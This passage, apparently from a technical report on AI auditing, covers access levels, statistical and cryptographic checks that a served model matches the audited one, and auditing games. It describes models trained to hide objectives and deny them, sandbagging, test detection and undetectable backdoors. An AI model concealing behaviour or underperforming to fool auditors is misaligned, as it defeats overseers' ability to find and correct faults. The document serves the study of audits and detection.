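Some of the technology needed to protect remote access is not ready. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is far from usable for large language models, according to Tlaie and Farrell. They were more hopeful about secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot see into, but did not know whether these could handle models with billions of parameters. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried an enclave system for evaluations, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

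The definition of code-access OI supports another reply to the security objection. A distinguisher reads the whole program but outputs a single bit, accept or reject, and the definition doesn't require a person to see the weights. A company could keep them on its own servers, run the auditor's tests there and send back the results, which is what Casper and colleagues mean by de facto white-box access. A million such results reveal at most a million bits, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion, so nobody could copy the model this way.

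Shorter secrets are harder to protect. The width of a network's layers, for example, is commercially sensitive but fits into fewer than 20 bits. Auditors also often have to explore a model before they know which test to run. Casper and colleagues describe a partial solution: auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model, to which they have complete access, and then submit the tests to be run on the real one.

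### What the theorem supports

Dwork and colleagues present their separation between sample access and query access as the first scientific grounds for the political argument that auditors of risk scores should be able to query the algorithm, not only see its past predictions. They are thinking particularly of courts. They write that, with a fixed amount of computing power, auditors who can query may perform significantly stronger tests.

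That is a fair description of the theorem, provided that the assumptions about hard computations hold and that queries help for the population in question. The theorem counts against rules that confine auditors to records. New York City's law on hiring tools comes close to such a rule because it favors historical data. Records are enough to compute the simple figures the law requires, so the theorem is a reason to let auditors do more than that.

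Casper and colleagues already agree with Cen and Alur on query access, however. They disagree about the next level, access to code. Dwork and colleagues have no lower bound specific to that level, so anyone who cites their theorem in favour of handing over weights is using a result about a different step.

Even with query access, a chatbot audit differs from the theorem's setting in several ways, and some of these differences are easier to fix than others.

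### Finding a substitute for Nature

OI compares predictions with real outcomes, but when a chatbot answers a chemistry question, Nature produces no outcome that the text is supposed to match.

In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) replace Nature with a written evaluation rule that takes an input and the model's answer and returns a verdict, such as "harmful" or "correct". The verdict can come from a computer, a human marker or even a physical experiment. The auditor then certifies the average verdict over a population of inputs. They show that accuracy, fairness between groups, calibration, harmlessness and average-case robustness all reduce to a few averages of this kind.

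This repair changes what the separation theorem is about. Suppose a company publishes, for every request, the probability that its chatbot's answer will break the rule. The predictor is now the company's forecast, and Nature is the chatbot combined with the rule. OI fits this case exactly, and an auditor can test whether the forecast is faithful. But the levels of access are now levels of access to the forecast. Since distinguishers never get to query Nature, the theorem no longer applies to the question of whether auditors should be able to query the chatbot.

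If a trusted reference model replaces Nature, the chatbot remains the predictor. The distinguisher sees a request and an answer from one of the two models, and tries to tell which model wrote the answer. Dwork and colleagues note that OI can be extended beyond yes-or-no outcomes, so the definition can accommodate this setup. The test would suit a company that has compressed or updated a model and wants to show that nothing else has changed.

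A pass would mean only that the model is as good as the reference, faults included. The comparison also penalises improvement. If the reference refuses 95% of a set of dangerous requests and the new model refuses 99%, a test that accepts refusals has an advantage of 0.04 on that set, so the new model fails if the limit is 0.01. An auditor who cares about safety would have to count only the differences that make the model less safe.

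Both repairs depend on people applying the rule consistently. Couteau and colleagues consider a company and an auditor whose verdicts may differ completely on a share ρ of inputs and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

Let g be the difference between the error the auditor must tolerate in a claim and the error it must catch. The protocol works only if g is larger than 2κ. If the two sides give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 3% of answers, κ is 0.03 and g must exceed 0.06. The auditor could not then use the protocol to distinguish an honest claim that 1% of answers are harmful from the same claim made when the true figure is 5%. Disagreement of this size is likely in the areas where audits matter most, since people often dispute what counts as safe or ethical.

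### From passing to being caught

The separation theorem concerns how much computing a program needs to pass every test in a class. A regulator wants to know how likely a particular auditor, with a given budget, is to find a given fault, and the theorem does not give that probability.

Ordinary statistics can supply this. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, so the auditor must state a requirement, a presumption and a tolerated error rate. Suppose the requirement is that a system fail on at most 1% of inputs, and the auditor sees no failures in 100 random inputs. If the law presumes compliance, the system passes, because nothing has disproved the presumption. If the law presumes non-compliance, the system does not pass, because one that fails on 1% of inputs would still have a 37% chance of showing no failures in 100. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 inputs.

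The choice of presumption therefore affects how much access companies will want to give. A company presumed compliant gains nothing by helping the auditor collect evidence, but one presumed non-compliant needs that evidence and may need a lot of it. A system that fails on only 0.5% of inputs would get through 300 inputs without a failure just 22% of the time, so its developer would want a longer test that allows for a few failures.

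Cen and Alur find that New York's law requires enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but does not name a presumption to test. A significance test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm one, so if the law presumes that a tool is fair, and the tool is fair, more data will not help the audit reach significance.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives bounds on how wrong an auditor may be about a model that misbehaves only on certain triggering inputs. The difficult case is one in which triggers are rare in the tests and common in use. A self-driving car might meet snow on almost none of its test drives and then go to a customer in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of triggers in the tests, δ their share in use, and L the difference in average harm between triggering and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For at least one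 of two models, one safe and one unsafe, any estimate of the risk in use from m random test inputs has an average error of at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

If triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs and half of real inputs, and L is 1, then the average error after 1,000 test inputs is at least 0.11. The true risks of the two models differ by 0.5.

Srivastava matches the paper's three types of auditor to sample, query and code access in OI, and shows that an auditor with white-box access can estimate the risk accurately. But the comparison is uneven, because the white-box auditor also receives inputs from actual use and a probe, a tool that reads the activations and detects triggers better than chance. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, Srivastava's theorem requires about 62,000 inputs from use, and as many from testing, to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with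 95% confidence. An auditor who had the same inputs from use but not the weights could reach the same accuracy by running the model on about 740 of them and averaging the harm, so in this example seeing what users submit helps more than seeing the weights.

### Tests chosen in advance

OI fixes the class of tests before the audit, whereas human testers improvise. But the class can contain every test up to a certain size, including query tests that choose each question in light of the previous answers. Passing every test in such a class therefore covers improvised tests, even ones invented next year, as long as they need no more computing than the limit allows. A large class does not help the auditor establish that a model passes, because nobody can run all those tests and there may be no efficient way to find one the model fails.

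What the developer knows beforehand also matters. Training a program to pass a known class of tests improves its predictions, but a developer who knows the actual questions can have the program memorise the answers. Couteau and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the auditor collects the inputs after training has finished and that the developer does not change the model afterwards.

When a program generates the inputs, both sides can agree on the program and take its random numbers from a public, unpredictable source, such as a lottery draw, so that neither side can choose convenient questions. But the result applies only to generated inputs, and few people are interested in a model's performance on those for its own sake. Brundage and colleagues would use secure test environments that prevent the company from observing the tests, so that auditors can reuse the tests.

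Improvising also makes false alarms harder to control. If an auditor checks 20 independent requirements, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a system that meets all of them still has a 64% chance of failing at least one check. The auditor can correct for this with stricter thresholds if the number of checks is known in advance. Cen and Alur warn that it often isn't, because the results of one audit may determine whether there is another.

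### Honest answers

In the theory, a query always returns the program's own answer. Cen and Alur likewise say that black-box audits have the advantage of showing faithfully how an AI system would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters can pretend when audited. This advantage holds only if the company connects the auditor to the same system its customers use. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation among the remaining problems.

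Interactive proofs can detect one kind of dishonesty, the false reporting of results. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 exam questions, the model answers 65% of them correctly, and the company wants to report 70%. The company marks all the answers and submits the marks, but it has to falsify at least 150 of them to reach 70%. The auditor then runs the model on 60 of the questions, chosen at random, and marks the answers itself. By checking only 60 answers, the auditor reduces the chance of missing every false mark to about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%.

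Couteau and colleagues prove that this reduction in the auditor's work is close to the best possible. Up to constant factors, the auditor has to evaluate 1/g answers, where g is again the gap between tolerable and intolerable error, while the company evaluates 1/g². If the inputs come from the real world, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² of them, however much the company helps.

The protocol does not help if the company has substituted a safer model, because both sides would then be marking the wrong model's answers. The auditor needs separate evidence of the model's identity. Access to weights does not provide that evidence, since the company could just as easily hand over the wrong weights.

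A chatbot may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. The program is the same function throughout, so formally nobody has cheated, but the auditor's inputs differ from those of ordinary users in some way that the program detects. The remedy is again to test on inputs from real use, or on inputs that the model cannot distinguish from them.

Companies can also mislead by omission. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit that correctly finds a company's main product well controlled but misleads about the company as a whole because it leaves a riskier internal model unexamined. They say that even an auditor with white-box access to all models and several years to work could miss sophisticated deception. Only the fourth level of their scheme is meant to catch it, through tamper-evident records of computing use, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.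 In January 2026 they considered that level infeasible. They also recommend a much simpler rule from financial auditing, under which auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

### Arguments about knowledge and arguments about cost

An auditor with unlimited queries and time could learn everything about a program's behaviour by trying every input. Code can therefore add knowledge only if the auditor has limited queries and computing power, or wants to know about something other than behaviour. Many of the arguments for white-box access are that it lets auditors do the same work faster.

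| What the auditor gains | Kind of argument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients for finding failures | Cost | Many queries can often approximate them |
| Probabilities behind the output | Cost | Repeated sampling gives the same figures more slowly |
| Developer's code and settings | Cost | Auditors could rebuild them over weeks or months |
| Filters tested separately | Neither | The company can switch them off without sharing weights |
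| Behaviour after fine-tuning | Principle | Answers before fine-tuning do not determine it |
| Hidden rules | Principle, for a limited auditor | The trigger may be too rare to find with queries |
| Concepts inside the network | Principle | Different mechanisms can produce the same answers |
| Intentions and procedures | Principle | Neither queries nor weights contain them |

Access to the weights or output probabilities can save an auditor a very large number of queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. An auditor who estimates the gradient by changing one number at a time needs 150,529 queries, while someone with the weights gets the whole gradient in a single backward pass. If a chatbot gives a particular forbidden answer once in 1,000 attempts, the auditor needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the output probabilities, the auditor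 needs only one run to calculate how likely that exact wording is, although the same forbidden content could appear in many other wordings.

Arguments about the resources an audit requires are no weaker than others, since OI itself defines an auditor by its computing limit. But a company can answer them by giving the auditor more time, more queries or a better interface, without disclosing anything secret.

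Fine-tuning can reveal differences between models that no number of queries to the unmodified models would. Two models can give identical answers to every input and still react differently to further training, because one retains knowledge that the other never had. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. This matters most for models whose weights are public or might leak, and for those that customers can fine-tune themselves. The argument supports letting auditors fine-tune a model, which a company can do through an interface without handing over the weights.

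Srivastava's paper also gives an example of a hidden rule that an auditor can find by reading the code but not by querying the model. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves if a secret scrambling function turns the second part into the first. An auditor who can only submit inputs has practically no chance of finding a matching pair, but one who can read the function in the code can pick any second part, scramble it to get the first, and trigger the fault with one query.

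A slightly different design would defeat that auditor. If the model stores a scrambled password and checks each input against it, the auditor can see the check in the code but cannot work out the password. Some backdoors are undetectable even in the weights, so an auditor who finds no hidden rule cannot conclude that there is none.

Attacks on the activations combine both kinds of argument. They need less computation than attacks on the input, and they can support a stronger conclusion. If a model behaves safely under every change to its activations within some range, it also behaves safely on every input that would produce such a change. But an attack may find a harmful set of activations that no input could produce, so such a failure doesn't by itself prove that the model is dangerous.

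Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as an example of inspecting a network for concepts. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the network's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence against political sycophancy than any number of sample conversations. The reasoning is sound for the representations from which the network computes its answer, since the answer cannot depend on information they lack. Testing the early layers would not help, because they contain the user's words whether or not the chatbot is sycophantic. Auditors can also try only some classifiers, and the information may be present even if those classifiers fail to find it.

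Even with full access to a model and its weights, an auditor needs documents and interviews to establish some of what Casper and colleagues want to know: why developers made certain choices, how they responded to bad results in their own tests, and whether they had the right to use their training data. Cen and Alur make a similar point about U.S. law, which often considers intent when assigning blame.

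## Statistical and cryptographic checks that the audited model is the one in use

A certificate applies only to a particular program, so a bound on how often one chatbot gives dangerous answers is of no use to a customer whose requests go to another. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to run a different model from the one an auditor examined. Storing the weights at lower precision (*quantisation*) saves memory and computing time, and a busy service may send some requests to a smaller model. An auditor therefore also has to certify that the model in use behaves like the one it tested.

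In this task the auditor is almost literally a distinguisher. It has the weights of the audited model and can generate as many genuine answers as it likes. These take the place of Nature's outcomes, and the live service's answers take the place of the simulated ones. Write x for a prompt, y* for an answer from the reference weights and y for an answer from the service. The service passes a test A with limit ε if

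|Pr[A(x, y*) = 1] − Pr[A(x, y) = 1]| ≤ ε

This auditor can run the same prompt on the reference model a thousand times, whereas a medical board gets one outcome per patient and waits five years for it. Comparing against the reference model also penalises improvements, but that is acceptable here because any difference counts against the claim that the two models are the same.

### Testing live services with queries

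*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 services run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each service offered one of four versions of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models. The basic test used about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, which asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia.

The test compares answers to the same prompt in pairs. A pair's score is the number of positions at which both answers have the same token (a word or part of a word) or, for the live services, the same character. Let R be the average score of two reference answers, S that of two answers from the service, and M that of one answer from each. The test statistic estimates

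D = R + S − 2M

If R is 12, S is 14 and M is 11, then D is 4. If the service runs the reference model, the three averages differ only by chance, and D is close to zero. To learn how large D can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly calculates it for two sets of answers that both come from the reference weights.

This measure depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose the reference model answers "yes yes" or "no no" and the service answers "yes no" or "no yes", with each model splitting its answers evenly. R, S and M are then all 1, and the measure will not detect the difference however many samples the auditor takes. A pass is therefore evidence only against differences that appear at individual positions.

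In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, so it typically missed the change about 23% of the time. It was much weaker against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Of the 31 live services, 11 (35%) differed from Meta's weights at both precisions. The thresholds that Gao and colleagues chose would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One service's version of Llama was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

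A failed test does not show why the answers differ. Some of the 11 services may have had faulty or unusual software instead of a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with random sampling switched off. The services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

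### Small and occasional substitutions

Cai and colleagues also tried classifiers trained to recognise a model by its style. In earlier work, such classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but they did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantised version. Gao and colleagues' test could detect some quantised models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, its power fell to roughly the false-alarm rate.

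*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls such partial substitution *dilution*. Suppose a test accepts 10% of the reference model's answers and 90% of a substitute's. If the substitute answers every request, the auditor needs about 12 answers to detect it with 95% confidence. If it answers one request in twenty, the service's acceptance rate is 14%, and the auditor needs about 4,600 answers. The gap between the service's acceptance rate and the reference model's shrinks in proportion to the share of substituted answers, so the number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of that share.

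*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares the service's answers with answers generated from the reference weights. The auditor sends the service a prompt once and generates, say, 100 answers to the same prompt from the reference weights. The auditor then scores all 101 answers by how unlikely their wording is under the reference model and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly. For a fixed number of requests, this test had more statistical power than Gao and colleagues' test in all the settings Zhu and colleagues tried. It also works with ordinary user requests, so its results can apply directly to customer traffic.

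If the auditor knows the random numbers the service uses, it can replay a particular answer from the reference weights instead of comparing distributions. *DiFR* (2025) found that this method could detect even subtle misconfigurations. Its experiments do not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by using a smaller model to draft the text.

All of these tests need the reference weights. For a closed model, an outsider can only compare one service with another, usually a reseller with the developer's own service. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions near the limit of a model's knowledge. In a trial on 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 control comparisons.

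*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied resellers that do not document where their answers come from. Of 24 model offerings from three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test and another 3 deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and that a service that passes once may change later. This kind of comparison also can't show whether the developer's own service still runs the model that a regulator tested.

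Changes over time appear to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months, using the probabilities of a single token, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Nobody had an independent record of the changes, so some may be false alarms. Still, an identity check is weak evidence of which model a service is using months later.

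### When the company may adapt its answers

A fairness auditor often has no reference model and can only query the company's system about a set of applicants and rely on the answers. OI assumes that these answers are honest. A separate line of research examines what an auditor can establish without that assumption.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that the company never contradicts an earlier answer and that the auditor knows which class of programs the company's system belongs to. The auditor wants to estimate a quantity μ, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates. The *μ-diameter* is the largest difference in μ between any two programs in the class that fit all the company's answers so far.

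Suppose there are 10,000 applicants, 5,000 in each group. The auditor queries the company's program on 500 applicants from each group, and it approves 40% of both. If the program could be any function at all, the auditor can infer nothing from these answers about the other 9,000 applicants. The true gap in approval rates could be anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9, so the μ-diameter is 1.8. Choosing a different 1,000 applicants would not reduce it.

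Now suppose the auditor knows that the program approves everyone above some cutoff on a known score. The auditor can locate the cutoff with 14 questions by halving the range each time. Only one way of dividing the 10,000 applicants then fits the answers, so the μ-diameter is zero. Flexible models are harder to audit because they are closer to the first case. A large neural network can give almost any set of answers to the auditor's questions and still behave differently on other inputs.

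*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) is about checking whether a company is honest as well as fair. The auditor starts from a *prior*, a set of models that the auditor could reasonably expect the company to use. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 past cases, 500 from each group, and knows that 60% of one group and 40% of the other were qualified. Any model that approves both groups at the same rate must be wrong about at least 100 of these cases. Suppose the auditor considers a model plausible only if it makes at most 120 errors.

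If the company's answers show equal approval rates and 160 errors, no plausible model could have produced them, so the auditor can conclude that the answers are dishonest, provided its prior is right. With equal rates and 105 errors, the answers are consistent with a fair and honest company, but they do not prove that the company is either, because it may use another model for its customers. A stricter prior that allowed only 90 errors would not help, because no plausible model would then be fair, and the auditor could reach its verdict without asking the company anything.

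The problem with flexible models disappears if the company has to commit to its program before it learns which applicants the auditor will ask about. With random samples of about 880 applicants from each group, the auditor can then estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however complicated the program is. But the auditor needs a way to make sure, without seeing the program, that the company doesn't change it.

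### Proofs from an untrusted company

Cryptographers solve the first part of this problem with a *commitment*, a short string that the company calculates from its weights and publishes. Nobody can feasibly find different weights that match the string, and some commitments also reveal nothing about the weights. The company then has to prove that its answers come from the committed model.

An *interactive proof* lets an auditor with little computing power check a claim by a company with much more, by asking questions that the company cannot predict. A simple case is a check by Freivalds that Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, describe. Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that two tables W and X, each with 10,000 rows and columns, multiply to give Y. The standard method of multiplying them takes 10¹² multiplications.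 Instead, once the company has fixed Y, the auditor picks a random row of numbers r and checks whether

(rW)X = rY

This takes about 3 × 10⁸ multiplications. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong Y passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a typical 31-bit prime. The order matters because a company that knew r in advance could prepare a wrong table that passes.

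According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff applied this idea to machine learning and called it *PAC verification* ("probably approximately correct" verification). A company claims that its predictor is nearly as accurate as the best rule in a stated class. An honest company must be able to convince the auditor, and the auditor must reject a false claim with high probability, whatever the company does.

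PAC verification could help with one of the hardest problems in a record audit, searching a rich class of groups for one that a program treats badly. This search is as hard as agnostic learning. But if a company claims that no such group exists, it is claiming that no rule in the class predicts its program's errors much better than chance, which is the kind of claim PAC verification is meant to check. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* constructs protocols in which checking takes less work than learning, though only for certain classes of yes-or-no functions.

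A *zero-knowledge proof* also keeps the company's secrets. It has to meet three conditions:

- Completeness: an honest company can always convince the auditor.
- Soundness: a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing.
- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns that the claim is true and nothing else.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor picks a dataset, and the insurer proves its hidden model's accuracy on that dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does the same for language models. The auditor sees the architecture, the test texts, the commitment and the claimed score, but not the weights or the network's intermediate values. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) also has the company commit to its training data. The company first proves that training on these data produced the committed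 weights, and then answers any audit question that the two sides can write as a function of the data and weights. The company can therefore prove some outside-the-box claims, such as whether the training data contain a certain kind of record, without disclosing the data.

### One protocol, step by step

Lim and Yong's protocol proves only a random part of each computation, which makes its steps easy to follow. They tested it on Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

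1. The company commits to the weights, and the auditor gets an authenticated copy of the information it needs to check proofs.
2. The company runs the model on a prompt. The protocol divides the computation into 163 segments, each of which passes its results to the next.
3. The company commits to the values at every boundary between segments. Lim and Yong call this sealing.
4. Only now does the auditor, or a public source of random numbers, select 3 of the 161 middle segments.
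5. The company proves that the arithmetic in those three segments is correct. It always proves the first and last segments as well, because they connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.
6. The auditor checks the five proofs and the connections between all the segments.

Producing the proof took 1,259 seconds on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory. The proof was 4.34 MiB, and checking it took 46.3 seconds and did not require the weights.

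The auditor's chance of catching an error depends on how many segments are wrong. If 80 of the 161 middle segments are wrong, the chance that all three selected segments are correct is (81 × 80 × 79)/(161 × 160 × 159), or 12.5%, so the auditor catches the error 87.5% of the time. If only one segment is wrong, the chance of selecting it is 3/161, or 1.9%, and it takes 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of catching it. The company could also prove every segment, but that would take much more computation. The protocol is not zero-knowledge, so the proofs may reveal something about the weights.

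Other systems prove the whole computation. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) covers all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B and every token of a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve. According to Solberg, FlashProve hides the weights and handles Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters and appears to be the largest model with a published proving speed. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework meant to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

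| System | Model | Measured proving speed | Hides weights | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds for one run | No | 5 of 163 segments |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | No | Every layer and every token of the reply |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU | Yes | By default, the one token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens |

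Proving a computation still takes far longer than doing it. Solberg reports a factor of 41 to 50. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial set-up needs to process the same text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured factors of 249 to 341 for the 2024 system zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model.

These factors would make it expensive to prove every reply of a popular chatbot, but an audit involves far fewer replies. Solberg's system proves a request of 4,096 tokens for 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving a model's answers to 3,000 exam questions of this length would cost about $190 and take one GPU a little over three days.

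Some checks require less computation but rely on other assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that lets the auditor inspect a small part of a committed computation in about 12 milliseconds. The method assumes that a substituted model's internal values would be distinguishable from the real ones, and its proofs disclose some of the weights. Cai and colleagues tested a secure enclave, in which the processor certifies which program it is running. The enclave reduced the service's throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but the auditor has to trust the hardware manufacturer.

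### What a valid proof leaves open

These proofs need exact arithmetic, whereas commercial services use rounded numbers whose last digits vary with the hardware. Lim and Yong, Solberg, and Anthropic therefore replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86% of positions, and Lim and Yong's version of a smaller model did so at about 85%. Unless the company also serves this version to its customers, the proof certifies a different model from the one in use.

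Song's system avoids the problem by checking random samples of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding, but its guarantee is weaker. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples per reply instead of 315, and about 6.6 times the proving work. The complete system has run only on small models so far.

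A proof about an audit exam does not show which model answers customers. To show that, the company also has to attach a proof to each ordinary reply, and customers have to check that it refers to the same commitment as the audit. Even then, a commitment identifies a set of weights but not everything around them. Song's commitment includes hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words, but the first version leaves out separate models that filter or summarise the replies. FlashProve does not check random sampling and accepts a reply that the company has cut short as a valid shorter reply.

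The proof also covers only the stated property. If the insurer proves that its model is 95% accurate on the auditor's dataset, it has proved nothing about claims outside that dataset or about how the errors are distributed across groups within it. The training proofs in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* show that the company used the committed data, but they don't rule out tampering with the data beforehand. A model with a backdoor can still come with a valid proof of its test score, as long as the test does not contain the trigger.

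## Controlled experiments that vary the auditor's access

An auditor who knows exactly which model it is examining still has to find out what is wrong with the model. To measure how often auditors succeed, researchers run *auditing games*, in which they plant a property in a model, keep it secret from the auditors, and compare the auditors' reports with the property they planted.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published a game in which four teams with different levels of access examined a language model. The model's hidden objective was to exploit faults in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found this objective.

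Four teams are too few to learn much about the effect of access. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. A single failure is also weak evidence of how often a team with that access would succeed, since a team that succeeds 95% of the time still fails one time in twenty. The same people cannot repeat the audit, because they now know the answer.

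### One agent with thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours and four training methods. Each version was also trained not to admit its behaviour when asked. Some versions flatter every user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

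The agent investigated each version until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses. A separate model judged whether any of them was right. In all thirteen set-ups, the agent could set the version's instructions and hold long conversations with it. In twelve, it also had one extra tool. The agent made 16 attempts on every version in each set-up, or 896 attempts per set-up.

Seven of the extra tools needed only queries. Three of them let the agent write the beginning of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue a text outside the chat format. Another three did the same things but used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and returned all the results. The last supplied reports from Petri, a program that tests models in invented scenarios.

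The other five tools work on the model's activations. Two *steer* the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, such as one associated with honest answers. The *logit lens* translates activations into the words they would predict, a *sparse autoencoder* breaks them into features that people can label, and an *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about them.

| Extra tool | Access | Attempts that found the behaviour |
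|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Answer openings, user messages or plain text | Queries | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model | Queries | 51.6–58.0% |
| Reports from Petri | Queries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The effect of the white-box tools depended on the training method. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one of the four methods, made almost no difference for another, and lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points for the other two. Over all 56 versions, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

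In theory, an auditor can ignore access that doesn't help, but the agent didn't ignore its extra tools, and some of them misled it. Under honesty steering, for example, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its limited effort investigating them. By contrast, the helper model gave the agent no new access but raised the success rate by about 17 to 23 points. Without the helper, the agent never tried the plain-text tool in two thirds of the attempts that offered it. The theory compares the best tests each kind of access allows, whereas this experiment measures which tests one agent happened to run.

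White-box tools helped a lot with some behaviours. One behaviour is arguing against AI regulation when a specific law comes up. On one version of a model with this behaviour, the agent discovered it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but also in 15 when a helper model wrote the openings of the model's answers. Another behaviour is giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but sampling user messages with a helper worked in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another.

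The experiment cannot measure a false-alarm rate, because all 56 versions have a hidden behaviour. An attempt also counts as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong. A regulator can therefore learn from these results which tools help the agent find hidden behaviours, but not how much to trust the agent when it reports a fault.

### Models that keep a secret

Queries also did best in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained six models of three kinds. The first kind gives hints about a secret word, the second follows a coded instruction, and the third answers as if it knew whether the user is a man or a woman. All six deny having a secret. The auditor was a smaller language model that had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of an extra tool.

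When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the most effective techniques were writing the beginning of the model's answer and having the model write the user's side of the conversation. These techniques raised the success rate above 90% for the second and third kinds of model. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of the secret. No technique worked well on direct questions about the secret words.

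Cywiński and colleagues classify the two best techniques as black-box, although having a model complete the user's message requires more than standard commercial access. A company can therefore let auditors run considerably better queries than its customers can, without sharing any weights.

### A game with honest models in it

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports on a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which auditors could also lose by suspecting an honest model. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. One team prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability on at least one test. A second team, the auditors, had to identify them. A verdict counted as correct if the auditors' confidence that a model was underperforming was at least 90% for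 an underperforming model, or at most 50% for an honest one.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect activations, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they recommended for use was one of the two underperformers. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. They classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

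One of the false alarms concerned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had the original as a trusted model for comparison, but they were 95% confident that the copy was underperforming, partly because they expected the test models to be more capable than the trusted one. Comparing the weights would probably have exposed the copy, but the rules barred the auditors from working out where the test models came from.

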